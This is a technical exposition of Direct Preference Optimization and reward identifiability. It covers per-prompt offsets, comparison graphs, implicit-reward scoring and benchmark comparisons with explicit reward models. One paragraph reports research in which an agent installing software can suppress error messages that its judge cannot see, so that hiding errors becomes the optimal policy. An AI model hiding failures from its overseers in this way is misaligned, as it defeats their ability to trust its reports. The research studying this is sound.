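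If a model also estimates the noise from the same comparisons, they again fail to determine the reward's scale. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study a model in which each response's quality has a normal distribution with its own mean and standard deviation. If two responses have means 1 apart and standard deviations of 1, judges prefer the better one 76% of the time. They do so equally often if the means are 10 apart and the standard deviations are 10. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) finds a similar problem when each prompt has its own noise scale. Known margins in fixed units of reward can separate the noise from the reward gaps, but only with at least two comparisons per prompt. Most prompts in the paper's training data had only one pair.

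If the Bradley-Terry model is false, the fitted gaps can be wrong even with infinite data. Suppose three responses have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and judges' preferences follow the normal curve instead of the logistic one. Judges then prefer the first to the second 84% of the time, and the second to the third equally often. The logistic curve converts each of these probabilities into a gap of 1.67. They prefer the first to the third 97.7% of the time, which converts into a gap of 3.76. The two smaller gaps add up to 3.34, so no set of rewards fits all three probabilities. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* shows that when a policy can't represent the true reward, DPO fits the implicit reward whose predicted probabilities are closest to the true ones in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by its number of comparisons. The same proof works when the judges follow another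 curve, so the fitted gaps then depend on which pairs the dataset contains.

In this example, the responses stay in the right order. Sun and colleagues argue that this is enough because a reward's purpose is to pick out good responses, and it is enough when a developer samples several responses and keeps the one with the highest score. DPO also needs the right gaps between rewards, because the Gibbs formula uses their sizes. At β = 1, if DPO fits a gap of 1.67 where the true gap is 1, the ratio of the better response's probability to the other's is multiplied by 5.3 instead of 2.7. A larger β could correct for this if every gap were stretched by the same factor, but not if the factor varies with the size of the gap.

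Comparisons can leave more than a constant undetermined. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers judges whose choices also depend on how much attention they pay to the rewards and on default tendencies unrelated to reward. If attention and defaults can vary freely between pairs, any reward fits the comparisons. For example, a 73% preference for B over A could mean that B's reward is higher by 1, or that B's reward is lower by 1 and a default in B's favour, perhaps for longer answers, outweighs the difference. More comparisons of the same kind cannot show which explanation is right.

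### Comparisons across prompts, ratings and anchors

A dataset with 10,000 prompts leaves 10,000 constants free, because f(x) can take a different value for each prompt. Comparisons between responses to different prompts would reduce that number. If judges decide whether y₁ is a better response to x₁ than y₂ is to x₂, the gap between the shifted rewards is

r(x₁,y₁) − r(x₂,y₂) + f(x₁) − f(x₂)

The choice probability now fixes f(x₁) − f(x₂) at zero. If 9,999 such comparisons linked all the prompts, and each were repeated many times, f(x) would have to be the same for every prompt, leaving only a single constant free.

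Sun and colleagues point out that the Bradley-Terry model allows comparisons between responses to different prompts. They also argue that these comparisons are easier to label accurately, since the gaps in reward are larger on average. In their model, if rewards within each prompt vary with a standard deviation of 1, annotators mark the better of two random responses about 67% of the time. If average rewards also vary between prompts by the same amount, the figure for random pairs across prompts is about 73%. This assumes that annotators find a given gap equally easy to judge in both cases, which may not hold when they have to decide whether a poem is a better response to its prompt than a tax answer is to its own.

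Standard DPO couldn't use comparisons between responses to different prompts, because the prompts' partition functions don't cancel. Training would need an estimate of β · log Z(x₁) − β · log Z(x₂), perhaps by learning an extra quantity for each prompt.

One known reward per prompt would be enough to determine the constant. If response A has a true reward of 1 and an implicit reward of −0.334, the offset is 1.334, and adding it to the other implicit rewards for that prompt recovers their true values. Absolute ratings also determine the offset, though less exactly. When a model's scores for a prompt are all too high or too low by the same amount, the loss for predicting ratings increases, but the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't change.

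*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested whether this helps in practice. They trained explicit reward models on HelpSteer, where people rated the helpfulness of responses from 0 to 4. All the models learned the differences between ratings within each prompt. One version was also trained to match each prompt's average rating, and another was not. They then pooled responses to 1,123 new prompts and had each model select the top 30%. With models of 1.7 billion parameters, the responses selected by the version trained on averages had ratings 0.12 points higher. However, the version trained without averages ranked slightly more pairs of responses to the same prompt correctly (76.1% against 75.3%). Accuracy within prompts is therefore a poor guide to whether scores are comparable between prompts.

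In a second experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted each prompt's average score, measured on separately generated responses, from the scores of six existing reward models. This left every ranking within a prompt unchanged but lowered the average rating of the selected responses by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Three of the models had learned only from pairwise preferences, so their loss did not determine each prompt's average score. Those averages were still informative, presumably because one network scores all prompts with the same parameters, and what it learns about quality on some prompts carries over to others.

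DPO's implicit reward cannot benefit in the same way. An explicit reward model can give higher scores to all the responses to one prompt, but DPO's implicit reward cannot, because π/π_ref must average 1 under the reference model on every prompt.

Anchors can also restore the scale when a model estimates the noise. Fang and colleagues label each response by whether it exceeds two fixed thresholds of quality. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 2, and a response exceeds the first 84% of the time and the second 16% of the time. The mean is then one standard deviation above 0 and one below 2, so the mean and the standard deviation are both 1. In their experiments, external reward models or language models acting as judges supplied the labels, so the recovered level and scale are those of the external scorer and include its errors.

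Some methods instead use only quantities from which the offsets cancel. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) scores each response under its own prompt and a transformed version of the response under a counterpart prompt. The two prompts can have different offsets, so the gap between the two scores means little by itself. The method uses how this gap varies between responses to the same prompt, which the offsets don't affect.

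### When the missing information matters

Whether the undetermined part of a reward matters depends on what the reward is used for. Skalse and colleagues group together all the rewards that would produce the same observations in a given type of data. No learning method can use that data to tell the members of a group apart, but the data are still sufficient for a task if all the rewards in a group lead to the same result on it.

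Comparisons between responses to the same prompt provide exactly the information needed to find the optimal policy under the KL penalty. Lemma 2 shows that all rewards in an equivalence class have the same optimal policy. Conversely, the Gibbs formula implies that two rewards with the same optimal policy differ only by a function of the prompt. The constant that comparisons leave undetermined for each prompt therefore has no effect on the optimal policy. However, these comparisons don't determine which of two prompts received the better response, or whether any response to a prompt was good enough to use.

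Economists have a similar problem with models that infer what people value from their choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces DPO back to Daniel McFadden's 1974 logit model of choice. It warns that a reward fitted to comparisons may produce a useful policy without measuring welfare.

Skalse and colleagues also work out what various kinds of data determine when an agent takes a series of steps and receives a reward at each. Comparisons between complete series, including ones with different starting points, determine the total reward, called the return, up to one constant shared by all starting points. Exact numerical returns determine that constant too. If we treat prompts as starting points and responses as series of steps, the first result corresponds to comparisons across prompts and the second to absolute ratings. Even exact returns don't determine the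 reward at each step, because moving reward from one step to another can leave the total unchanged.

These results assume that the judges see everything that affects the reward. Lang and colleagues find that without this assumption, comparisons can leave more than a constant undetermined. In one of their examples, an AI agent installs software and can suppress error messages, while the judge sees only a log. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the judge thinks the two cases are equally likely, comparisons determine only the average of their rewards. Raising one reward by 100 and lowering the other by 100 wouldn't change any of the judge's choices, so no one could detect the difference from comparisons, even with infinite data and exact knowledge of the judge's beliefs. But it could make the optimal policy one that hides errors.

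Lang and colleagues tested four small simulated cases of this kind. Standard RLHF didn't find the optimal policy in any of them, and a version that modelled what the judge could see found it in three. In one of those three, the comparisons left the reward ambiguous, and the researchers attributed the success to luck. Their explanation of standard RLHF's failures in these settings also applies to DPO, which fits its implicit reward to the same choices.

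## Using the log-ratio to score responses

A DPO-trained model can serve as a reward model without further training. Its scores lack a per-prompt constant, so they can be used to rank responses to one prompt but not to compare responses to different prompts. Its rankings are also often less accurate than an explicit reward model's, and in experiments much of the difference was due to the exact wording of the responses.

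### Computing the score

The calculation takes one pass through each model and generates no text.

1. Format the prompt as in DPO training and append the response, including the marker that ends it.
2. Run the text through the trained model and add up the log-probabilities of the response's tokens, leaving out those of the prompt.
3. Do the same with the reference model from DPO training.
4. Subtract the reference total from the trained model's total, and multiply by β.

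Suppose β = 0.1. One response has a log-probability of −142 under the trained model and −139 under the reference model, and another has −98 and −90, respectively. The log-ratios are −3 and −8, so the implicit rewards are −0.3 and −0.8. The first response ranks higher, even though the trained model is far more likely to produce the second and training made both less likely. The margin of 0.5 corresponds to a predicted 62% chance that judges prefer the first response.

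Multiplying by β doesn't change the ranking, and the scoring formula in *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, omits it. β is needed to turn a margin into a preference probability. Dividing by the number of tokens, however, can change the ranking. For example, a log-ratio of 4 over 200 tokens is higher than one of 3 over 100 tokens, but its average per token is lower. The DPO loss uses totals, so scoring should too. Code should also add the log-probabilities in 32-bit precision. For magnitudes between 128 and 256, the 16-bit bfloat16 format can represent only whole numbers, so rounding error can reach 0.5, which is large next to a log-ratio of 3.

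Replacing the reference model with a different one adds an error that varies between responses, so it doesn't cancel. If the reference model is unavailable, *Reward Auditor* (2025) sets its probability to 1 for every response, which leaves only the trained model's log-probability. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) found that this worked well in an experiment in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO to score mathematics solutions, and had it pick the best of 64 solutions from each of three models. The chosen solutions were correct 28.8%, 57.0% and 72.2% of the time with the reference model, and 27.8%, 57.6% and 73.2% without it.

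Yuan and colleagues argue that the reference model can be treated as uniform, so that its log-probability is a constant and cancels. The cancellation is exact only for responses of equal length, because a model that gives every token the same probability gives longer texts lower probabilities. In Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation project, log-probability alone predicted human choices no better than chance. Developers who want to drop the reference model should first test scoring without it on labelled pairs like those they intend to score.

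The saving is largest when the generator is small. In the same experiment, generating and scoring solutions from a 7-billion-parameter model took about 3.0 times as much compute as generation alone when scoring used both models in the log-ratio, and 2.0 times as much with an ordinary reward model. With a 70-billion-parameter generator, the ratios were 1.22 with both models and 1.11 with an ordinary reward model.

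### Uses that the missing constant allows

A perfectly trained model's implicit reward for a response is the true reward minus an offset that depends only on the prompt, β · log Z(x). A use of the implicit reward is valid if these offsets cancel.

| Use | Valid? | What happens to the offsets |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking responses to one prompt | Yes | All the responses have the same offset |
| Picking the best of n responses | Yes | All the responses have the same offset |
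| Labelling a new pair of responses | Yes | They cancel in the margin |
| Comparing margins from different prompts | Yes | They cancel within each margin |
| Comparing two systems' average scores on the same prompts | Yes, with one scoring model | They cancel prompt by prompt |
| Comparing responses to different prompts | No | They differ by an unknown amount |
| Applying one acceptance threshold to all prompts | No | The true standard varies from prompt to prompt |
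| Averaging scores over prompts as a measure of quality | No | The average offset is unknown |

The invalid uses would need further information, such as one known reward or an absolute rating for each prompt.

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) compares margins, selecting training pairs by the gap between the implicit rewards of their two responses. Any per-prompt constant cancels out of this gap.

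Picking the best of n by implicit reward differs from picking the response that the trained model is most likely to produce. The log-probability under the trained model equals the log-probability under the reference model plus the implicit reward divided by β, so it also favours responses that were likely before training. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) looked for likely responses with beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial responses at each token. With five beams, DPO-trained models' summaries won 10–15% more often against the preferred human summaries, as judged by GPT-4. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and won less often. Searching harder for a high score can therefore produce worse responses with DPO too, as it did with the explicit reward models of Stiennon and colleagues.

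### How the offset can reverse a ranking

Suppose two prompts each have two possible responses, the reference model gives each response a probability of 0.5, and β = 1. Both responses to the first prompt are good. The reference model does much worse on the second prompt, where one of the two responses is very poor.

| Prompt | Response | True reward | Optimal probability | Offset | Implicit reward |
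|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 5 | 0.731 | 4.620 | 0.380 |
| 1 | B | 4 | 0.269 | 4.620 | −0.620 |
| 2 | C | 1 | 0.953 | 0.355 | 0.645 |
| 2 | D | −2 | 0.047 | 0.355 | −2.355 |

The implicit rewards have the right order and gaps within each prompt, but not across prompts. C scores higher than A, although C's true reward is 4 lower. This happens because C is far better than the only other response to its prompt, so training raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.953, while A is only slightly better than B.

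An acceptance threshold of 0.5 would accept C and reject A and B, both of which are much better. A threshold of 0 would accept A and C but reject B. Averages mislead too, because over responses from the optimal policy, the second prompt has a higher average implicit reward than the first (0.50 versus 0.11) but a lower average true reward (0.86 versus 4.73).

Thresholds can be unreliable even for explicit reward models, whose scores contain some information about each prompt's level. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set thresholds that kept 30% of the responses in one half of the HelpSteer ratings dataset. The same thresholds kept 26–35% of the other half, but for five of the six models they kept 46–60% of the responses in HelpSteer2.

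### What the level does measure

The average implicit reward measures how far training has moved the policy from the reference model. It equals β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) over responses from the policy and −β · KL(π_ref ‖ π) over responses from the reference model. The policy's average on its own samples is therefore positive whenever it differs from the reference model, even if the preference labels were random. At β = 0.1, an average of 2 on these samples means a KL divergence of 20. If this average rises between two checkpoints, the policy has moved further from the reference model, but its responses may be better or worse.

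The average implicit reward over the reference model's responses starts at zero and can only be negative after training. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues use this to explain why implicit rewards often fall during DPO training. Developers commonly make the reference model by fine-tuning on the preferred responses. Those responses are then roughly samples from the reference model, so their average implicit reward has to fall. The argument is only approximate for a real dataset, because a fine-tuned model doesn't reproduce the distribution of its training responses exactly. In a run on Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the implicit rewards of preferred and rejected responses both fell while the margin between them grew. Without the initial fine-tuning, the average showed no clear trend, and the preferred responses kept positive rewards.

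In their centring experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted each prompt's average score from explicit rewards. If that average were taken over responses from DPO's reference model, the centred reward would be r(x,y) − E_ref[r], and the implicit reward of the optimal policy would equal this minus β · KL(π_ref ‖ π*). For A in the example, the centred reward is 0.5, the divergence is 0.12 and the implicit reward is 0.38. For C, they are 1.5, 0.855 and 0.645. DPO's score is therefore a centred reward minus a term that is larger on prompts where training moved the policy further.

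Centring made selection across prompts worse by replacing 23–50% of the responses each reward model had selected. The responses that dropped out averaged 3.15–3.31 on a 0–4 rating scale, and their replacements averaged 2.65–2.92. This suggests that filtering a dataset by DPO's implicit reward would lose similar information, though the experiment didn't include a DPO model.

### Scores for individual tokens and steps

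The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the implicit reward is too. One could read each token's term as the reward for that token, or add up the terms within each step of a mathematics solution to try to find the step that went wrong. Models that score steps are called process reward models, and they are normally expensive to train because someone has to label every step.

To see what a token's share means, define the value of a partial response p as

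V(p) = β · log E_ref[exp(r(x,y)/β)]

where the average is over the ways in which the reference model might complete p. Before the first token, V is β · log Z(x). After the last, only one completion remains and V is the reward itself. The Gibbs formula implies that β times the log-ratio for one token of the optimal policy is V after the token minus V before it. A token's score is therefore the change it makes to the prospects of the response. Reinforcement learning calls this the token's advantage.

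Suppose β = 1 and a solution has two steps, each equally likely to be good or bad under the reference model. The reward is 2 if both steps are good and 0 otherwise.

| First step | Second step | Reward | First step's score | Second step's score | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 2 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 1.05 |
| Good | Bad | 0 | 0.48 | −1.43 | −0.95 |
| Bad | Good | 0 | −0.95 | 0 | −0.95 |
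| Bad | Bad | 0 | −0.95 | 0 | −0.95 |

A good first step has a positive score because it makes a reward of 2 possible. After a bad first step, nothing can change the outcome, so even a good second step scores 0. The scores therefore don't measure the quality of each step on its own.

The scores would be the same if judges rewarded each step separately, giving 1 for a good first step, then 1 for a good second step or −1 for a bad one, and 0 for everything after a bad start. The four totals are still 2, 0, 0 and 0, and comparisons between complete solutions depend only on totals. More generally, suppose Φ is any function of the partial response that is zero when the response is complete. If each token's reward is increased by the value of Φ after the token minus its value before, every comparison and the optimal policy stay the same. When the tokens' rewards are added up, the intermediate terms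 cancel and, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out, only a term that depends on the prompt remains, which is the per-prompt constant. This rule is called potential-based shaping, and Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues use it to extend the equivalence classes of rewards to tokens.

Yuan and colleagues prove a similar result for any trained model, optimal or not. Let q be the total of the token scores up to some point in a response. Then

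q = β · log E_ref[exp(implicit reward/β)]

where the average is again over the reference model's completions. The proof is short, because exp(implicit reward/β) is π/π_ref, and averaging this ratio over the reference model's completions gives the ratio for the partial response. The total q lies between the average and the maximum of the completions' implicit rewards. It approaches the average as β grows and the maximum as β shrinks. After a good first step in the example, q is 0.48, between an average of 0.05 and a maximum of 1.05.

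This result lets a developer compute step scores from a model trained only on complete responses. However, the identity holds for any two language models, including untrained ones, so it guarantees that the step scores are consistent with the model's implicit reward for complete responses, but not that this reward is accurate.

Only experiments can show that the step scores are useful. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues took a correct summary of a Reddit post asking whether to negotiate a job offer and inserted two errors, changing the salary from 38k to 250k and the position from entry-level to management. The token scores picked out both errors and changed little elsewhere. This is encouraging, but one example can't establish an error rate.

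Yuan and colleagues tested step scores on a larger scale. They sampled eight solutions to each of 33,000 mathematics problems, paired correct solutions with incorrect ones, and trained with DPO at β = 0.05. They then chose among new solutions by scoring each on its worst step. Averaged over three generators and sets of 4, 16 and 64 candidates, the chosen solutions were correct 50.4% of the time, compared with 47.8% for their version of Math-Shepherd. Math-Shepherd labels each step by sampling many continuations and checking how often they reach the right answer. But choosing among solutions tests the score of the whole solution, and a model can do it well without locating errors.

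In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that a loss on complete responses leaves the steps "only weakly identified", because many ways of dividing the total log-ratio among the tokens fit the training labels equally well. Their alternative, IPVRM, keeps the log-ratio but trains its total up to each point in a solution, divided by the number of tokens, to predict whether the final answer will be correct. They tested error location directly on ProcessBench, which asks a model to find the first error in a solution, and also evaluated IPVRM on choosing among several solutions.

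| Base model | Method | Error location (F1) | Correct when choosing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | DPO | 27.8 | 26.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | IPVRM | 39.1 | 28.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | DPO | 42.4 | 46.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | IPVRM | 45.6 | 46.8 |

F1 measures accuracy out of 100. DPO's disadvantage is much greater at locating errors than at choosing solutions, as the argument predicts, but it shrinks from 11.3 points to 3.2 with the larger model. Some of the disadvantage may come from a change of format, because the solutions in ProcessBench are formatted differently from those in the training data, while the candidates for choosing came from the same model as the training data.

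Other work also suggests caution about scores for single tokens. *Se-DPO* (2026) compared the 20% of tokens with the largest implicit rewards at different checkpoints of a training run and found limited overlap. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) trained agents that act over many turns and got better results from implicit rewards for whole steps than from token-level rewards, which it describes as too noisy.

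### Accuracy compared with explicit reward models

An explicit reward model and a DPO-trained model can start from the same language model and learn from the same pairs with the same loss. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared how often each scored the preferred response higher. They used three instruction-tuned models of 2 to 7 billion parameters and set β to 0.03. In three of the five settings, they trained on one dataset and tested on five others. In the other two, they changed only the source of the responses or only the type of prompt between training and testing.

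On new data from the training distribution, neither method had a clear advantage; the explicit reward model won 52% of the comparisons. On other datasets, it won more than 90%. Across the five settings with distribution shift, DPO's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at most.

A difference of a few points can matter when the scores are used to label new training data. Lin and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model with DPO, which raised its win rate against GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval benchmark from 5.9% to 10.1%. They then twice generated new responses, labelled pairs of them and trained the model again. Labels from an explicit reward model raised the win rate to 13.9%. Labels from DPO's implicit reward also helped, but less, raising it to 11.1%.

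Recent benchmark results are consistent with this. On RMGAP, Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO scored 55.4, while Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an explicit reward model of similar size, scored 70.0. The two models have different training data, so the type of reward may not explain the whole gap.

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both types of reward model on the same data, starting from six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They found that the implicit reward generalises worse in some respects, but not all. The table gives average accuracies, where random guessing would score 0.5.

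| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat pairs | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| Chat | Chat pairs, paraphrased or translated | 0.665 | 0.602 |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 0.621 | 0.720 |
| Mathematics | New pairs from the same dataset | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| Mathematics | Another mathematics dataset | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 0.505 | 0.517 |

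The implicit reward did much worse than the explicit reward model when the subject stayed the same but the wording changed. When the subject changed, it did better after training on chat and about equally well after training on mathematics, where both were close to chance. The one difference from Lin and colleagues' results is that the explicit model also had a clear lead on new chat pairs from the training distribution. Razin and colleagues explain that such pairs resemble the training pairs in meaning but use different words.

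### Why wording matters more to the implicit reward

As a language model processes a text, it computes a list of numbers, called a hidden representation, that reflects much of the text's meaning. An explicit reward model calculates its score directly from the hidden representation of the whole response, whereas the implicit reward depends on the probabilities of the particular tokens in the response.

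Razin and colleagues worked out how one training step on a pair changes the score of another response. To simplify the math, they assumed that training changes only the final layer, so hidden representations stay fixed. For an explicit reward model, the other response's score rises if its hidden representation is closer to the preferred response's than to the rejected one's, whatever words it uses.

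The change in the implicit reward is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the new response and one from the training response. Each term is the similarity of the contexts in which the two tokens appear, multiplied by a coefficient. For the preferred response, the coefficient is positive if the tokens are the same, but it can be negative if they differ, especially if each is likely in the other's context. Suppose a model begins an answer with "Yes" 40% of the time and "Sure" 30% of the time, with the rest spread thinly over other words. If the preferred response begins with "Yes", the coefficient for "Sure" is about 0.25 − 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.45. So training can lower the score of a response that means the same as the preferred one. The signs reverse for the rejected response, so training can also raise the score of a rewording of it.

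The effect is extreme when responses are one token long. The loss then depends only on the difference between the final-layer outputs for the preferred and rejected tokens, so training never adjusts the outputs for any other token. Two tokens absent from the training data keep equal implicit rewards for every prompt, and accuracy on such pairs stays at 0.5 however long training lasts. Under the same assumptions, an explicit reward model can rank unseen tokens correctly if the hidden representations separate good responses from bad ones.

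The implicit reward can rank longer responses less accurately than chance. Razin and colleagues used prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and trained on four hand-written responses that agreed (preferred) and four that disagreed (rejected). Both types of reward model ranked these responses perfectly. When the responses were paraphrased, the explicit reward models still ranked them all correctly, but the implicit reward was higher for agreement only about 2% of the time. The whole model was trained, including its hidden representations, so the effect doesn't depend on the theory's assumption that those representations stay fixed. But eight fixed responses are an unusually narrow training set, and the drop in accuracy was much smaller with ordinary chat data.

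### Scoring good responses without being able to write them

Razin and colleagues prove that DPO doesn't have to learn to write good responses before it can recognise them. A policy's implicit reward can be at least δ higher for every correct response than for every incorrect one, even if the policy's total probability of a correct response is no more than exp(δ/β) times the reference model's. This rules out another possible explanation for the accuracy gap, that DPO has a harder task because its reward comes from a model that must also learn to generate text.

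One such policy multiplies the reference probability of each correct response by exp(δ/β) and rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. If the reference model produces a correct response once in 10¹² attempts, the new policy does so about once in 45 million. Its log-ratio ranks every correct response above every incorrect one, even though the policy would almost never produce a correct response.

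They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, closed routes through a network that visit every point exactly once. Such routes are easy to check but generally hard to find. A 1-billion-parameter implicit reward model trained on pairs of valid and invalid routes ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward model. When asked to produce routes, the implicit reward model produced no valid ones, even for networks from the training data.

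Yuan and colleagues observed a similar split in mathematics. Their DPO-trained model was the best at choosing solutions, but training reduced its own accuracy at solving the problems from 45.2% to 25.8%. The model trained with KTO, another preference loss, was the worst at choosing solutions and the only one to get better at solving problems, reaching 46.6%.

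## What a finite set of pairs leaves undetermined

If judges compare every response to a prompt, only one policy fits the comparisons, even though DPO's implicit reward is missing a constant. Real datasets contain only a few responses per prompt, often just two, so many policies fit the comparisons equally well. Some of these policies are much worse than the reference model.

### One comparison among four responses

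In the example with four responses, suppose that judges compare only A and B, many times, and prefer B 73% of the time. The DPO loss is lowest when the margin between B and A is 1. At β = 1, this gives

π(B)/π(A) = e × 0.3/0.5 ≈ 1.63

The data determine only this ratio. The table compares the reference model with three policies that share it and therefore have the same DPO loss. The last column gives the penalised objective.

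| Policy | A | B | C | D | Average true reward | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.199 | 0.001 | 1.10 | 1.1 |
| Optimal policy | 0.358 | 0.584 | 0.052 | 0.005 | 1.54 | 1.3 |
| Most probability on C | 0.036 | 0.058 | 0.905 | 0.001 | 0.16 | −1.0 |
| Most probability on D | 0.036 | 0.058 | 0.001 | 0.905 | 2.87 | −3.1 |

The last two policies put about 0.91 of their probability on responses that nobody judged. One usually produces the worst response and the other the best, but both do worse on the objective than the untrained model. Their implicit rewards are also misleading. Under the third policy, C's implicit reward is 1.5 and B's is −1.6, although B's true reward is 2 higher than C's.

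*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (Jiang, Huang and Wei, 2024) states the general rule that multiplying the probabilities of both responses in a pair by the same number M leaves the DPO loss unchanged. This is a common shift of the two log-ratios, since log M is added to both and cancels in their difference. In the table, M is 0.1, and the probability taken from A and B goes to C or D.

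In two-stage RLHF, a policy that often produced C would receive a large KL penalty. DPO has no separate KL penalty, and its loss depends only on the log-ratios of the judged responses.

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, split the DPO loss into two parts whose combined gradient equals that of the original loss. One part uses the labels to raise the log-probabilities of responses that win more than half the time and lower those of the others. The other part, the penalty, ignores the labels and pulls the log-ratios of each pair of responses together. If training computed the penalty over all possible responses, it would include pairs with one judged and one unjudged response, so shifting the log-ratios of all judged responses by the same amount would increase the loss. Standard DPO computes the penalty only on the labelled pairs, where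 such a shift has no effect.

### The comparison graph

The comparisons for a prompt form a graph, with a node for each response and an edge between any two responses that judges have compared. If the graph is in separate parts, no number of comparisons within those parts can rank a response in one against a response in another, as Bong and Rinaldo (2021) explain in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*. Adding a constant to all the rewards in one part doesn't change the difference in reward between any two compared responses, so each part has its own free constant.

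Probabilities must sum to 1, which removes one of these freedoms, so a graph with k parts leaves k − 1 numbers in the policy undetermined. If judges compare only A and B, the graph has three parts: A with B, C alone, and D alone. The two undetermined numbers are the total probability of A and B, and how the rest is split between C and D. Also comparing C with D would leave one number undetermined, and then comparing A with C would leave none.

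Connecting n responses to a prompt takes at least n − 1 compared pairs, and there are far too many possible responses for a dataset to include that many pairs. With one pair per prompt, each prompt's comparison graph has a single edge, and every response outside that pair is not connected to any other.

Even a connected graph doesn't guarantee finite estimates. Bong and Rinaldo, crediting Ernst Zermelo (1929) and Lester Ford (1957), state that the estimates are finite exactly when a chain of wins leads from every response to every other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) restates this condition using a graph with an arrow from each winner to the response it beat, in which one must be able to get from any response to any other by following the arrows.

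Suppose that B beats A once and A beats C once. These comparisons connect all three responses, but C has never won, so no chain of wins leads from C to the others. Raising B's reward and lowering C's always improves the fit, so the best-fitting gaps are infinite. If C also beat B once, the wins would form a loop, and the best-fitting rewards would be finite and, by symmetry, equal.

*Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) gives a simpler sufficient condition: the graph is connected, and in every compared pair each response has beaten the other at least once. A pair fails this condition when all m of its labels agree. If judges prefer one response with probability p, the chance of this is pᵐ + (1 − p)ᵐ. It is 100% for one label, whatever the value of p, and with p = 0.73 it is 41% for three labels and 4% for ten.

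Even when the estimates are finite, their accuracy depends on the graph. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, bound the error for a pair partly by its effective resistance, the electrical resistance between the two nodes if every edge is a resistor. If judges compare only D with B, B with A and A with C, all equally often, the resistance between D and C is three times that between neighbours.

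### One label per pair

Most preference datasets have one label per pair, and DPO treats that label as if judges would always choose the same way. The loss for the pair therefore keeps falling as the margin m grows. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the observed labels can easily all agree even when the true preference is, say, 80%. The Bradley-Terry model then implies an infinite reward gap, and the optimal policy never produces the rejected response, whatever the value of β.

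Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, work out the consequences for a whole dataset. They assume that no response appears in more than one pair and that the policy has a separate parameter for each response. Their Proposition 1 states that for every pair and any positive β, all policies that minimise the DPO loss satisfy

[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] / [π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)] → ∞

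The pairs have no responses in common, so training can set each margin independently of the others. Each pair's loss tends to zero only as its margin tends to infinity, so minimizing the total loss drives every margin to infinity.

By Corollary 1, if the reference model gives every response a probability strictly between 0 and 1, a policy minimises the loss exactly when every rejected response has probability 0 and every preferred response has a positive probability, however small. If the only label prefers B to A, a policy that produces B once in a million times and C the rest of the time achieves the same minimum as one that always produces B. So some policies that minimise the loss almost never produce any response from the training data.

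β changes how quickly training approaches this end point but not the end point itself. To see this, suppose that each response has its own adjustable score, which a softmax converts into probabilities, and that training follows the gradient in small steps. For a single pair, the margin after an amount of training t satisfies

eᵐ + m = 1 + 2β²t

The margin therefore grows roughly with the logarithm of t. A gap of 10 between the two log-ratios gives a margin of 1 at β = 0.1 and 10 at β = 1, and reaching that gap takes about 81 times as much training at β = 1. But the gap passes 10 in both runs if training continues. Optimisers such as Adam, commonly used to train language models, weaken this slowdown by rescaling small gradients.

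Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues showed the effect with three responses, a, b and c. They labeled each pair once, with a preferred to b, b to c, and a to c. They trained a policy with one parameter per response for 18,000 steps. At every penalty weight they tried, DPO moved all the probability to a, even though b had won one of its two comparisons.

They suggest that two-stage RLHF is less vulnerable than DPO in practice because it trains a separate reward model, which DPO lacks, and developers regularise that model. The regularised model underfits the labels, so its reward gaps stay finite and the KL penalty can still hold the policy near the reference model.

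### A finite target for the margin

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' alternative is Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which gives the margin a finite target. Its loss for a pair is

(log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] − 1/(2τ))²

where τ is the penalty weight, the counterpart of β. The loss is zero when the two log-ratios differ by exactly 1/(2τ), and it rises if they move further apart. Suppose that a prompt has two responses, each with a reference probability of 0.5, and judges always prefer the first. DPO moves the first response's probability towards 1 for any β. Under IPO, it ends at σ(1/(2τ)), which is 0.993 at τ = 0.1, 0.62 at τ = 1 and 0.51 at τ = 10.

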